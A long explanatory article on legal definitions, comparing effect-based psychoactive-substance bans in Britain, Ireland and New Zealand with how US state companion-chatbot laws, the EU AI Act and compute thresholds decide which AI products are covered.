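Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) conceded that the Act's definition probably covers flowers, incense and air freshener, but called the point slightly frivolous because nobody was going to prosecute a florist. Florists don't have to rely on prosecutors' restraint, because the prosecution must also prove that the defendant meant to supply the substance for its psychoactive effect, as the law firm VHS Fletchers explains. The British offence therefore also contains a purpose test, without which the capability test would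 have been unworkable.

### Poppers and laughing gas

Poppers are liquids called alkyl nitrites, whose vapour gives a brief rush and relaxes certain muscles. Many gay men use them during sex. The government at first refused to exempt them, and critics in Parliament objected. In March 2016 the government's drug advisers argued that poppers did not need an exemption, because a psychoactive substance acts on the brain directly, while poppers widen blood vessels and affect the brain only as a consequence. The government accepted this, and shops kept selling poppers without an exemption.

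Defendants soon tried the same argument for nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. The pharmacologist David Nutt argued in a report for several of them that the gas affects the central nervous system only indirectly. The Court of Appeal declined to admit the report and, according to 2 Hare Court (2017), quickly rejected the argument because the Act draws no distinction between direct and indirect effects. A second ruling, *R v Rochester* (2018), confirmed that nitrous oxide is capable of producing a psychoactive effect. The decisions also weakened the argument for poppers, although shops kept selling them.

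The exemption for medicines caused more trouble with nitrous oxide. Dentists and hospitals use the gas as an anaesthetic, and caterers use small canisters of it to whip cream. In August 2017 judges in Southwark and Taunton decided that it was a medicinal product and therefore exempt, and the defendants went free. Earlier defendants had been convicted over the same gas, and Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* called the result a "legal lottery".

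The Court of Appeal settled the point later that year in *R v Chapman*, holding that whether a product is medicinal depends on the particular product and the context of its supply. According to 25 Bedford Row's *Case Round Up*, two facts decided the case: the manufacturer had made the canisters for catering, and the defendants meant to supply them purely for recreation. The gas in a hospital cylinder has the same structure and effect as the gas in a cream canister, so the court could distinguish them only by purpose.

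The rulings secured convictions, but they did not make laughing gas less popular. In England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had used it in the past year was 2.3% in both the 2013/14 and 2017/18 surveys. By 2023 sellers were offering much larger tanks, which a minister told the Lords were believed to have increased both the amount and the frequency of use (Parallel Parliament, *Nitrous Oxide Debate*, 2023).

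Seven years after Parliament banned drugs by their effects, the government went back to listing by name for one of the most popular of them. In November 2023 it placed nitrous oxide under the Misuse of Drugs Act, against its advisers' recommendation. Possession for recreational use became a crime, and the maximum sentence for supply rose from seven years to fourteen.

### Proving an effect without testing it on people

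A scientist can show directly that a substance can affect someone's mind only by giving it to a person, which is unethical when the substance is an untested and possibly lethal powder. British prosecutors rely on laboratory work instead. A forensic laboratory matches the seized sample to a reference substance, and scientists test that substance *in vitro*, meaning on cells or their components outside the body. An expert then tells the court what the results imply about a human user.

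The inference is fairly strong for synthetic cannabinoids because scientists know which brain receptor they act on and what happens when other drugs activate it. Defendants still challenged it, but the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports that several Crown Court judges found the substances in question to be covered. A drug that worked through an unfamiliar mechanism would be harder, since a test on one receptor would provide little information about it. If nobody has tested a compound, the police have to decide whether testing is worth commissioning.

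Irish police had more difficulty. In the first five years of the Irish Act, prosecutors won only a handful of cases, and officers complained that scientists could not supply the evidence of a drug's effects that the courts needed. Yet most of the shops had closed, so the law clearly made a difference despite few convictions.

### What happened after the British ban

The Home Office review compared conditions before and after the ban, using surveys, police data, health records and earlier research. Since the ban covered the whole country at once, the researchers had no comparison group, and they acknowledged that other causes might explain some of the changes. They used the term "new psychoactive substances" for the drugs that the Act covered.

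| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 16–59 who used them in the past year, England and Wales | 244,000 | 143,000 |
| Users who last got them from a shop, England and Wales | 25% | 13% |
| Telephone enquiries about them to the UK poisons service | 464 | 143 |
| Adults in treatment for them in prisons and other secure settings, England | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Deaths, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
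| Deaths, Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Newly identified substances, UK | 8 | 8 |

The ban's clearest success was in shops. Six months after it began, police forces reported that 31 "head shops", which sell drug paraphernalia, had shut and another 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 UK websites that the National Crime Agency had identified on the ordinary web, 68 closed or dropped the products when the ban came in, 17 said they were moving elsewhere in the EU, and 19 stayed active. By August 2017, only three of those 19 were still running.

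The inequality for avoidance, R + L < C, explains why the shops gave up. Under a structural ban, a shop could switch to a new molecule and keep its customers, so the lost profit L was small. Under a ban by effect, the only lawful redesign is a product with no effect, which almost nobody would buy, so L is close to the shop's entire profit. Lawful avoidance is then no longer worthwhile, and a seller must either leave the market or break the law.

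Shopkeepers had premises and stock to lose, and most left the trade. One officer said 14 of the 24 shops in the area had closed before police could deliver a warning letter. But other laws were partly responsible. A police operation in Scotland had nearly ended the shop trade there in late 2015, and officials in Northern Ireland had done the same with consumer protection rules. Calls to the poisons service had also fallen by about a third in the year before the ban.

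Street dealers, who were already breaking the law, took over some of the trade. Researchers in Manchester heard that dealers appeared almost immediately, often near the shops that used to sell synthetic cannabinoids. A Scottish drugs charity found that the price of a gram had risen from £7 to £12 over three years. Strength rose too, but the ban may not have been the cause, because stronger products were spreading worldwide at the time.

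The fall in use looks real. People aged 16 to 24 accounted for about 87,000 of the 101,000 drop in users. The survey covered use in the previous twelve months, so the first figure after the ban still includes some use from before it and probably understates the drop. The fall came almost entirely among people who used other illegal drugs. The ban alone presumably did not deter them, and the researchers thought higher prices and reduced supply were better explanations.

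Household surveys miss most people who are homeless or in prison, though, and these groups had some of the worst problems. Inspectors continued to find synthetic cannabinoids, debt and violence in most men's prisons. Use among children did not change significantly.

The figures for deaths are harder to interpret. The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* quotes official statistics showing that deaths fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017. The review's numbers are lower because it excludes deaths that involved only drugs covered by the older law, such as mephedrone, and counts deaths by date of occurrence rather than registration. The drop it found, from 42 to 30, is too small to establish a trend.

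Scotland's increase is much larger. Etizolam, a sedative related to Valium, contributed to 259 of the 304 deaths in the year after the ban, and most of the people who died of new psychoactive substances had also taken other drugs, such as heroin. Scottish deaths had already risen from 46 to 125 in the year before the ban, and they kept rising after it. Supplying etizolam was illegal only because of its effect until June 2017, when the government added it to the older Act by name.

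Parliament had also hoped to end the cycle of bans and substitutes. The review concluded that this had not happened, though the number of new substances was too small to prove much. Makers still have a reason to redesign drugs, because they serve many countries and some still ban drugs by structure. Britain gave them another reason by keeping both systems. Selling a new substance was no longer legal, but it could bring a shorter sentence than selling a drug banned under the older Act. In 2017 the average prison term was eight months for supplying a psychoactive substance and nineteen months for producing or supplying a Class B drug under the older Act.

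Transform, which campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, described the review in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) as an admission of extensive failure, citing the street trade and the continued arrival of new drugs. The Home Office concluded that most of the Act's main aims appeared to have been achieved. Both had evidence, since the ban ended a legal retail market and probably reduced casual use but had much less effect on people who already bought from dealers.

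Ireland's record is similar, with a longer follow-up. In national household surveys, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 3.5% in 2010–11 to 0.8% in 2014–15. These surveys are a better guide to current use than an EU poll of people aged 15 to 24, in which the share who had ever tried the drugs rose from 16% in 2011 to 22% in 2014. The poll had a small sample in each country, and someone who tried a drug once in 2010 would still count in 2014. However, the surveys cannot show how much of the fall was due to the effect-based law, because Ireland had banned about two hundred substances under its older drug law in May 2010, three months before the new Act began.

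### New Zealand puts the burden on the seller

New Zealand tried to create a legal market instead of closing one. Its Psychoactive Substances Act of July 2013 covers anything "capable of inducing a psychoactive effect (by any means)" in a user, which rules out the argument about poppers. All such products became illegal unless a regulator approved them, and the maker first had to show that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which officials had to make the case against a drug already on sale.

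The regulator allowed a few dozen existing products to stay on sale temporarily while their makers prepared full applications. The number of shops selling them fell from several thousand to fewer than two hundred. This concentrated customers at the remaining shops, and nearby residents complained of queues, disorder and visibly ill users. In May 2014, with an election due that year, Parliament cancelled all the temporary approvals.

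Parliament also barred the regulator from relying on animal tests to approve a product, after a public campaign against giving recreational drugs to animals. The scheme was meant to let makers sell any product they could prove was low risk, but this change left them no practical way to prove it. Researchers don't normally give a new drug to human volunteers until animal tests have suggested a safe dose, and laboratory tests on cells could not replace animal tests for this purpose. The regulator has never given any product full approval.

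An illegal trade in synthetic cannabinoids continued, and from 2017 dozens of people died after using them. In 2019 Parliament moved two of the compounds, AMB-FUBINACA and 5F-ADB, into the most serious class of the country's older drug law, listing each by name.

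## How do chatbot laws decide which products count as companions?

American states began passing laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Like drug lawmakers before them, their drafters had to choose whether to define the products by design or by effect. Twelve states had such laws by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each enacted a second law since that count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills proposed in 37 states in 2026.

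Gluck and Fryc (2026), analysts at the Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, offer a useful way to sort these laws. Their paper *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* divides definitions into capability-based, behaviour-based and intent-based, which correspond to the capability, behaviour and purpose tests. Its examples are California's 2025 law for capability, New York's 2025 law for behaviour, and the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, for intent, although the statutes don't fit these categories neatly.

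| Law or bill | What brings a product within it | Kind of test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | "Designed to simulate" a relationship through three behaviours | Purpose and behaviour | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | "Capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Capability | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | "Able to sustain a relationship" | Capability | Signed 24 March 2026, in force 1 January 2027 |
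| Oregon SB 1546 | "Designed to simulate" a relationship through three behaviours | Purpose and behaviour | Signed 31 March 2026, in force 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | "Simulates human conversation and interaction" | Behaviour, very broad | In force during 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Same definition as SB 243 | Capability | Became law 10 September 2026, main duties from 1 July 2027 |
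| New York S9051B | Generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Behaviour, very broad | Signed 28 October 2026, in force 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Designed or marketed to simulate companionship | Purpose | Proposed |

### "Capable of meeting a user's social needs"

California's SB 243, signed on 13 October 2025, defines a companion chatbot in *Business and Professions Code section 22601* as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Any modern chatbot has such an interface and gives such responses, so coverage depends mostly on "social needs", which the statute does not define.

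After the word "including", the definition lists two features. The system exhibits "anthropomorphic features", meaning human-like traits, and it can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A lawyer could read these as examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs, in which case a chatbot with no memory might still qualify, or as conditions that every companion chatbot must satisfy. If they are conditions, whether a chatbot needs some record of earlier sessions depends on what counts as an "interaction". It needs one if an interaction is a whole session, but if each exchange of messages counts, it can sustain a relationship within a single evening.

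*California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, reads California's SB 243 broadly, as probably covering any model that can hold a conversation of several turns and that a user can prompt to show human-like qualities. That describes most general-purpose models on the market, and the firm presumes that the legislature meant to include them. It contrasts SB 243 with the EU's AI Act, which applies according to a system's intended purpose. An office assistant that comforts a divorced customer easily meets the California test, and its maker's intentions matter only if an exception applies.

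### "Designed to simulate" a relationship

New York's law came first, in May 2025. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. Operators must tell users that the system is an AI and have a way to detect signs of suicide or self-harm.

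The Forum classifies this definition as behaviour-based, but the three listed behaviours follow the words "designed to". The law could therefore cover only companies that set out to simulate a relationship and chose these behaviours as the means. A court may instead infer the design from the behaviours, because software rarely remembers a user's divorce and asks how the user is coping unless somebody built it to do so. American juries have drawn similar inferences about drug sellers who labelled their powders "not for human consumption". The choice of reading matters most for general-purpose models, whose developers can plausibly deny having designed a companion even when the model shows the listed behaviours.

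The word "and" narrows the definition further, because a product must do all three things. A chatbot that remembered the details of a user's marriage and discussed them at length would not be an AI companion if it never raised the user's feelings unprompted. Raising feelings unprompted is probably the easiest of the three behaviours to remove.

New York also exempts any system that is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company's description of its product can therefore help keep the product outside the law under both the definition and this exemption.

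The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) repeats the three behaviours almost word for word and keeps "designed to simulate". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) again calls this a behaviour-based definition, under which a system must "actually exhibit" the listed behaviours. It adds that the law could reach tools that nobody designed or marketed as companions. That is possible if courts infer design from behaviour, but hard to reconcile with the text if they require proof of the developer's intent.

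A small grammatical change in Oregon's definition could help some operators avoid it. The definition refers to a system that uses AI or emotion-recognising algorithms "that are designed to simulate" a relationship, and the plural verb makes "designed" describe the technology instead of the finished product. An operator that licensed a general-purpose model could therefore argue that nobody designed the model for relationships, even if the operator had given the chatbot a name, a face and a flirtatious manner. A court might well reject this argument as contrary to the law's obvious aim.

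### How Washington changed its test

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) came closest to a pure behaviour test before legislators rewrote and passed it. That earlier version defined a companion chatbot as a system that "simulates a sustained human-like relationship" by doing the same three things as in New York, but it left out the words "designed to". It exempted general-purpose models unless a company offered, configured or deployed them as companions or they "behave as an AI companion". Under that last phrase, a developer's intentions would have been no defence.

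The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This is California's capability test without the reference to social needs. It also makes the ability to sustain a relationship clearly a separate condition, which California's "including" leaves in doubt. A House committee had kept the definition's original opening, but the House's amended version had new wording, which became law.

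The Forum put the Washington bill in its behaviour group in February 2026 and the enacted law in its capability group because legislators rewrote the definition before passing it. Both labels were right when the Forum applied them. The change probably made the law broader. To count as a companion under the original bill, an assistant had to remember its users, ask about their feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. Under the law, it only has to be able to sustain a relationship. Legislators also dropped the section on general-purpose models, but this did not exempt those models, because the final definition does not depend on whether a model has other uses.

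### Broader and narrower definitions elsewhere

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader. As Tobey and colleagues describe them, they cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, and they don't require a lasting relationship. Since chatbots simulate conversation by design, operators have little room to argue that the definition excludes their products. Whether a product escapes the law depends almost entirely on the exceptions.

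Connecticut also uses a capability test for one of its duties. An operator may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. An operator can easily tell whether its product simulates conversation, but it must also work out everything the product might foreseeably do with a child, which is much harder.

The GUARD Act has one of the narrower definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes it as covering systems designed or marketed to simulate companionship or emotional relationships. An app sold as a virtual girlfriend would clearly be covered. The office assistant probably would not be, however many customers confided in it, unless a court treated its remembering and comforting as evidence that it was designed for companionship. The bill was still pending in the spring of 2026,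 by which time several states, including Oklahoma, Missouri and Hawaii, had considered similar wording.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact emotionally with users. Like Washington's original bill, the draft described what a service does and did not require proof that anyone designed it for companionship. But it did not list memory or unprompted questions as conditions, so an operator could not avoid the rules just by switching one of them off. Somebody would still have to decide when a conversation becomes emotional interaction.

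### What "only", "solely" and "unable" do

Like Britain's ban on psychoactive substances, most of these laws start with a broad definition and then exclude some products. Of the twelve states in the September count, only Hawaii has no exceptions for business tools or other narrow uses. The usual exceptions are for customer service and office tools, video game characters, and voice assistants in household speakers. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have also sought exemptions for some of their key products.

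The exception for work tools makes a product's purpose matter in laws that otherwise depend on capability or behaviour. A few limiting words, which differ from state to state, determine how much the exception protects a general-purpose assistant.

California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance, but it is unclear whose use counts. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website uses it only for customer service, even if a customer tries to chat with it about something else. A subscriber to a general-purpose assistant decides what to use it for, and if one subscriber confiding in it is enough to defeat "only", hardly any such assistant is exempt. The Forum raised this problem in March 2026, noting that many bills leave unclear how they apply to a chatbot that serves several purposes. A drafter could solve it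 by exempting products according to their primary purpose, as New York did in 2025, but that gives more weight to how products are marketed.

Oregon's exception covers software that "operates solely for the purpose of" a longer list of activities, including education, financial services and support for patients in care facilities. It applies "regardless of the software's capability" to use natural language. A tutoring program can therefore converse fluently and remain exempt, as long as tutoring is its only purpose.

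Washington made its exception for business and customer-service bots harder to use. A bot does not qualify if it maintains a relationship across interactions "and" produces replies likely to stir emotion in the user. Read literally, the "and" means a bot loses its exemption only if it does both. An airline's chatbot could remember a passenger's previous trips and stay exempt, as long as its replies were unlikely to stir emotion. Washington also exempts classroom tools, but only narrow ones that serve specific curriculum goals and do not provide "open-ended conversational companionship".

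For video games, California requires that a character be limited to replies about the game and that it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. This is a strict condition for a character that runs on a general-purpose model, because a tester who gets it to discuss a forbidden subject even once has shown that it can. Oregon uses "does not respond", which refers to how the character behaves in play.

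Voice assistants are easier to exempt. California and Washington exempt a stand-alone speaker if it does not sustain relationships or produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. The exemption therefore depends on what the speaker actually does, whereas a chatbot on a phone is covered because of what it is capable of doing. Oregon omits this condition and exempts any stand-alone consumer device that "acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant", which might include a bedside device sold as a friend.

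### New York turns a definition into a list of banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It applies to a "covered AI companion", which means any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A product can meet this definition without acting as a companion, as ChatGPT and a homework tutor both do.

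The law then lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Some are obviously dangerous, such as outputs that promote suicide or encourage a child to keep secrets. Others are ordinary ways for a companion to behave: presenting itself as human or as having feelings, implying a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, and using flattery. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

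The law forbids operators to provide the features to any user in New York until they have used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so they cannot avoid these duties by not knowing who is under 18. An adult who skips the age check should also get the restricted version.

From January 2027, New York's 2026 law bans regulated products from using certain features with children. Two of these features come from the 2025 definition, where they helped to decide whether the state regulated a product. That definition included asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and the 2026 law bans outputs that contain them. The definition also included remembering users and discussing matters personal to them, and the 2026 law bans the use of health or personal information that a user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

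A company that removes unprompted emotional questions from its product escapes the 2025 law entirely, including the duty to have a crisis protocol. Under the 2026 law, the product would still be covered, and a company that removed those questions for minors would only be complying with the law. To escape the 2026 law, the company would have to stop the product from giving ongoing, adaptive responses, and it would then hardly be a chatbot. British head shops faced a similar problem in 2016, when they could lawfully redesign their products only by removing the psychoactive effect.

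The remaining way out is through the exceptions, which New York tightened in its 2026 law. The 2025 law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for research or technical help. The 2026 law borrows the earlier definition of an AI companion but not its exceptions. Its new exception for such tools applies only if the operator provides the product "solely" for that purpose and the product is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Customer-service bots must meet the same condition, but tools that a business uses internally need not.

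"Unable" is a hard standard for a general-purpose model to meet. Developers can instruct a coding assistant to decline personal questions and add a filter that blocks most of them, but users keep finding phrasings that get through. Very few coding assistants will qualify if "unable" means never, but many could if it means that the operator has taken serious steps to restrict the product. A court or the attorney general, who can write regulations, will have to decide which meaning applies.

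This law is so broad that it could restrict ordinary tutoring in an app for fourteen-year-olds, because New York has no exception for education. An app that introduced itself as "your tutor" might be implying a professional relationship or an authority role, which is on the list. Saying that it liked a pupil's second paragraph better than the first might count as offering a personal opinion. The app could presumably remember that the pupil struggles with fractions, but perhaps not that the pupil gets anxious before exams. Gluck, in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), noted that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

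### California keeps its definition and adds duties

California's second law, SB 1119, keeps SB 243's definition of "companion chatbot", according to the enacted text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces. It instead changes operators' duties to children, mostly from July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Operators that let children use their chatbots must also undergo independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for products already on sale.

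A child's account must start with push notifications and memory of earlier conversations turned off, and with use limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or to have a special understanding of the child, expressing romantic interest in the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

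California has therefore also started to restrict features that help make a product a companion. The definition includes the ability to sustain a relationship, and memory is one way to do that. A chatbot with its memory off is almost certainly still a companion under a capability test, because a parent can turn the memory back on, so the system can still do what the definition describes. Under New York's 2025 wording, an operator could argue that turning memory off removes one of the three required behaviours. With a capability test, turning memory off by default can protect children without taking the product out of the law.

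New York's law makes it unlawful to provide the listed features to a minor, while California's SB 1119 mostly requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed conduct, so one bad output is not automatically a breach. The two lists became more similar before SB 1119 passed. A July staff analysis of an earlier version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), suggested aligning the bill with New York's to address simulated intimacy and friendship. The staff's summary of that version does not mention the provisions on romantic interest, special understanding and emotional reliance, but the final law includes them.

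### Do the definitions cover too much?

Trade groups and some privacy professionals think the definitions cover products that aren't meant to be companions. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the California committee that SB 243's definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". Any rule for companion chatbots must therefore also suit a productivity assistant that a seventeen-year-old uses for school work. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a company that gives its shopping assistant a friendly personality to build loyalty "may easily stray" into Washington's law. The Forum has also warned that capability tests can cover tutoring and coaching tools whose main function isn't companionship.

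Another complaint is that operators cannot tell what the definitions cover. In its testimony, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), Reason Foundation called the definitions vague and asked for objective requirements based on "concrete product features". This is the usual argument for a rule over a standard. When Reason submitted the testimony in February 2026, the House had already replaced a list of fairly concrete features with the words "able to sustain a relationship". The old list was clearer, but it had the usual drawback of a rule, since it would also have shown a company which feature to remove to escape the definition.

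The sponsors' side does not deny that the definitions include general-purpose models. The California committee's staff wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", because they use the first person and emotional language, recall earlier chats and can flatter their users. The staff also cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has promoted the idea that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". On this view, a law that left these products out would be too narrow, whatever their makers call them.

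The staff's list of alleged harms supports this point. Of the eight cases in which people have linked a chatbot to self-harm, suicide or violence by teenagers and young adults, six involve ChatGPT and two involve Character.AI, which companies and critics alike regard as a companion product. The list does not show that ChatGPT is more dangerous, since it has far more users and many of the allegations are still unproven. Three of the six ChatGPT cases concern the planning of attacks, where companionship may have had little to do with the harm. The other three concern young people who confided in a general-purpose product and then died by suicide, and a definition limited to products sold as companions would have missed all three.

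Critics of broad definitions often point to California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared that the bill might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". His fear is understandable, because a general-purpose model is foreseeably capable of nearly any kind of conversation, and a cautious company might exclude all minors rather than promise that its chatbot could not behave harmfully.

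The veto is weaker evidence against broad definitions than it appears. Gluck and Fryc put AB 1064 in the behaviour group with New York's 2025 law, and the Forum regards that kind of definition as somewhat narrower than California's capability test. So Newsom vetoed a bill with the narrower kind of definition but a very heavy duty, and signed SB 243, which had the broader kind but light duties, such as crisis referrals and reminders to take a break. He seems to have been worried about the consequences of being covered. Connecticut's legislators have since enacted a restriction much like the one he vetoed, so from 2027 it should become clearer whether companies respond by shutting minors out.

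SB 1119 attaches heavier duties to a definition that legislators wrote for light ones. Industry groups had called a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too subjective, and the final text refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is hardly more precise. The law exempts universities that provide a chatbot only for educational use and employers that provide one only to staff, but no exception covers a secondary-school pupil who uses a general-purpose assistant at home.

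The new settings will therefore affect TechNet's seventeen-year-old. If the family hasn't linked a parent's account, the assistant will stop after an hour, allow no more than two hours of use a day, and by default forget what the pupil told it the day before. The legislature relaxed the memory limit for users aged 16 and over, who can reopen a stored conversation as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. A pupil can return to yesterday's conversation whether it was about an essay or a breakup, and the law treats the two alike unless the operator has identified the subject as one that poses a higher risk to children.

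## How do other AI laws define systems by how they are built or what they are for?

Most AI laws define a system by how developers built it or what its maker intends it for, unlike chatbot laws, which define a product by what it can do or how it talks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both tests. A broad definition of "AI system" determines whether the Act applies. A system's intended purpose then determines most of the duties attached to it, while a count of computing operations identifies the most powerful general-purpose models. California and New York rely mainly on a similar count, with a separate test of company revenue.

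### What counts as an AI system in the EU

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. Inference is the one that matters, because most of the others exclude very little. All software runs on a machine, a system need not adapt because the definition says only that it "may", and a system is autonomous enough if it produces an output that no human specified exactly.

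The Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to how developers build the system. To meet this part of the definition, they must have used machine learning, which learns from data, or methods that reason from facts and rules encoded by experts. This makes the definition largely a structure test. The Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards, forecasts that just repeat last week's average, and chess programs that search ahead using a fixed scoring rule.

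The boundary is unclear in places. The guidelines exclude the chess program but list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI. They also give logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have long used to score borrowers, as an example of an established method, but in a passage about speeding up mathematical optimisation, so a bank can't be sure whether its credit model is covered. A lender that wanted to avoid the Act might try replacing its machine-learning model with an older formula that works almost as well. Chatbot makers can't do this, because nobody knows how to build a fluent chatbot without machine learning.

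The guidelines don't bind the courts, and mistakes about whether something is an AI system often have little effect, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to be subject to no requirements under the Act. For example, an office assistant is plainly an AI system, but that alone places almost no duties on its maker.

### Three thresholds for training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model. Three compute thresholds now matter, and the last column of the table converts each into hours on one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

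| Operations | Source | What the figure decides | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines | Whether a model is general-purpose | 56,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Whether a model presumably poses "systemic risk" | 5.6 million |
| 10²⁶ | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Whether a model is a "frontier model" | 56 million |

The lowest threshold is a proxy for a capability test. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concluded that it could not list those tasks and chose an indicator that developers can check: more than 10²³ operations, plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model's actual capabilities override this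 indicator. A model that used 10²⁴ operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but not by promising good safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

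California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a fixed compute threshold for frontier models. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model must be designed for generality of output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

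Developers can estimate their position before training starts. For a standard language model,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

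Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only 60% of the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU threshold, but would have no obligations under SB 53 for that model. A model of the same size would reach the American threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

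The count depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train and stayed below the lowest threshold. Another, with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was slightly above 10²⁵.

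### How capability rises without counted compute

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, performed close to the leading American models of the time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If it used all its parameters for every token, the estimate would be 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. A more efficient design can therefore keep a model below a threshold based on operations, even if the model is no less dangerous.

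This is part of a longer trend. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, performance that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ three years later. The Commission doesn't count the compute a company uses for experiments to find better training methods, although those experiments may explain why the final run needed so little compute.

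Developers can also use *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher. The developer must count the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, including discarded data, but not the compute used to generate publicly available data.

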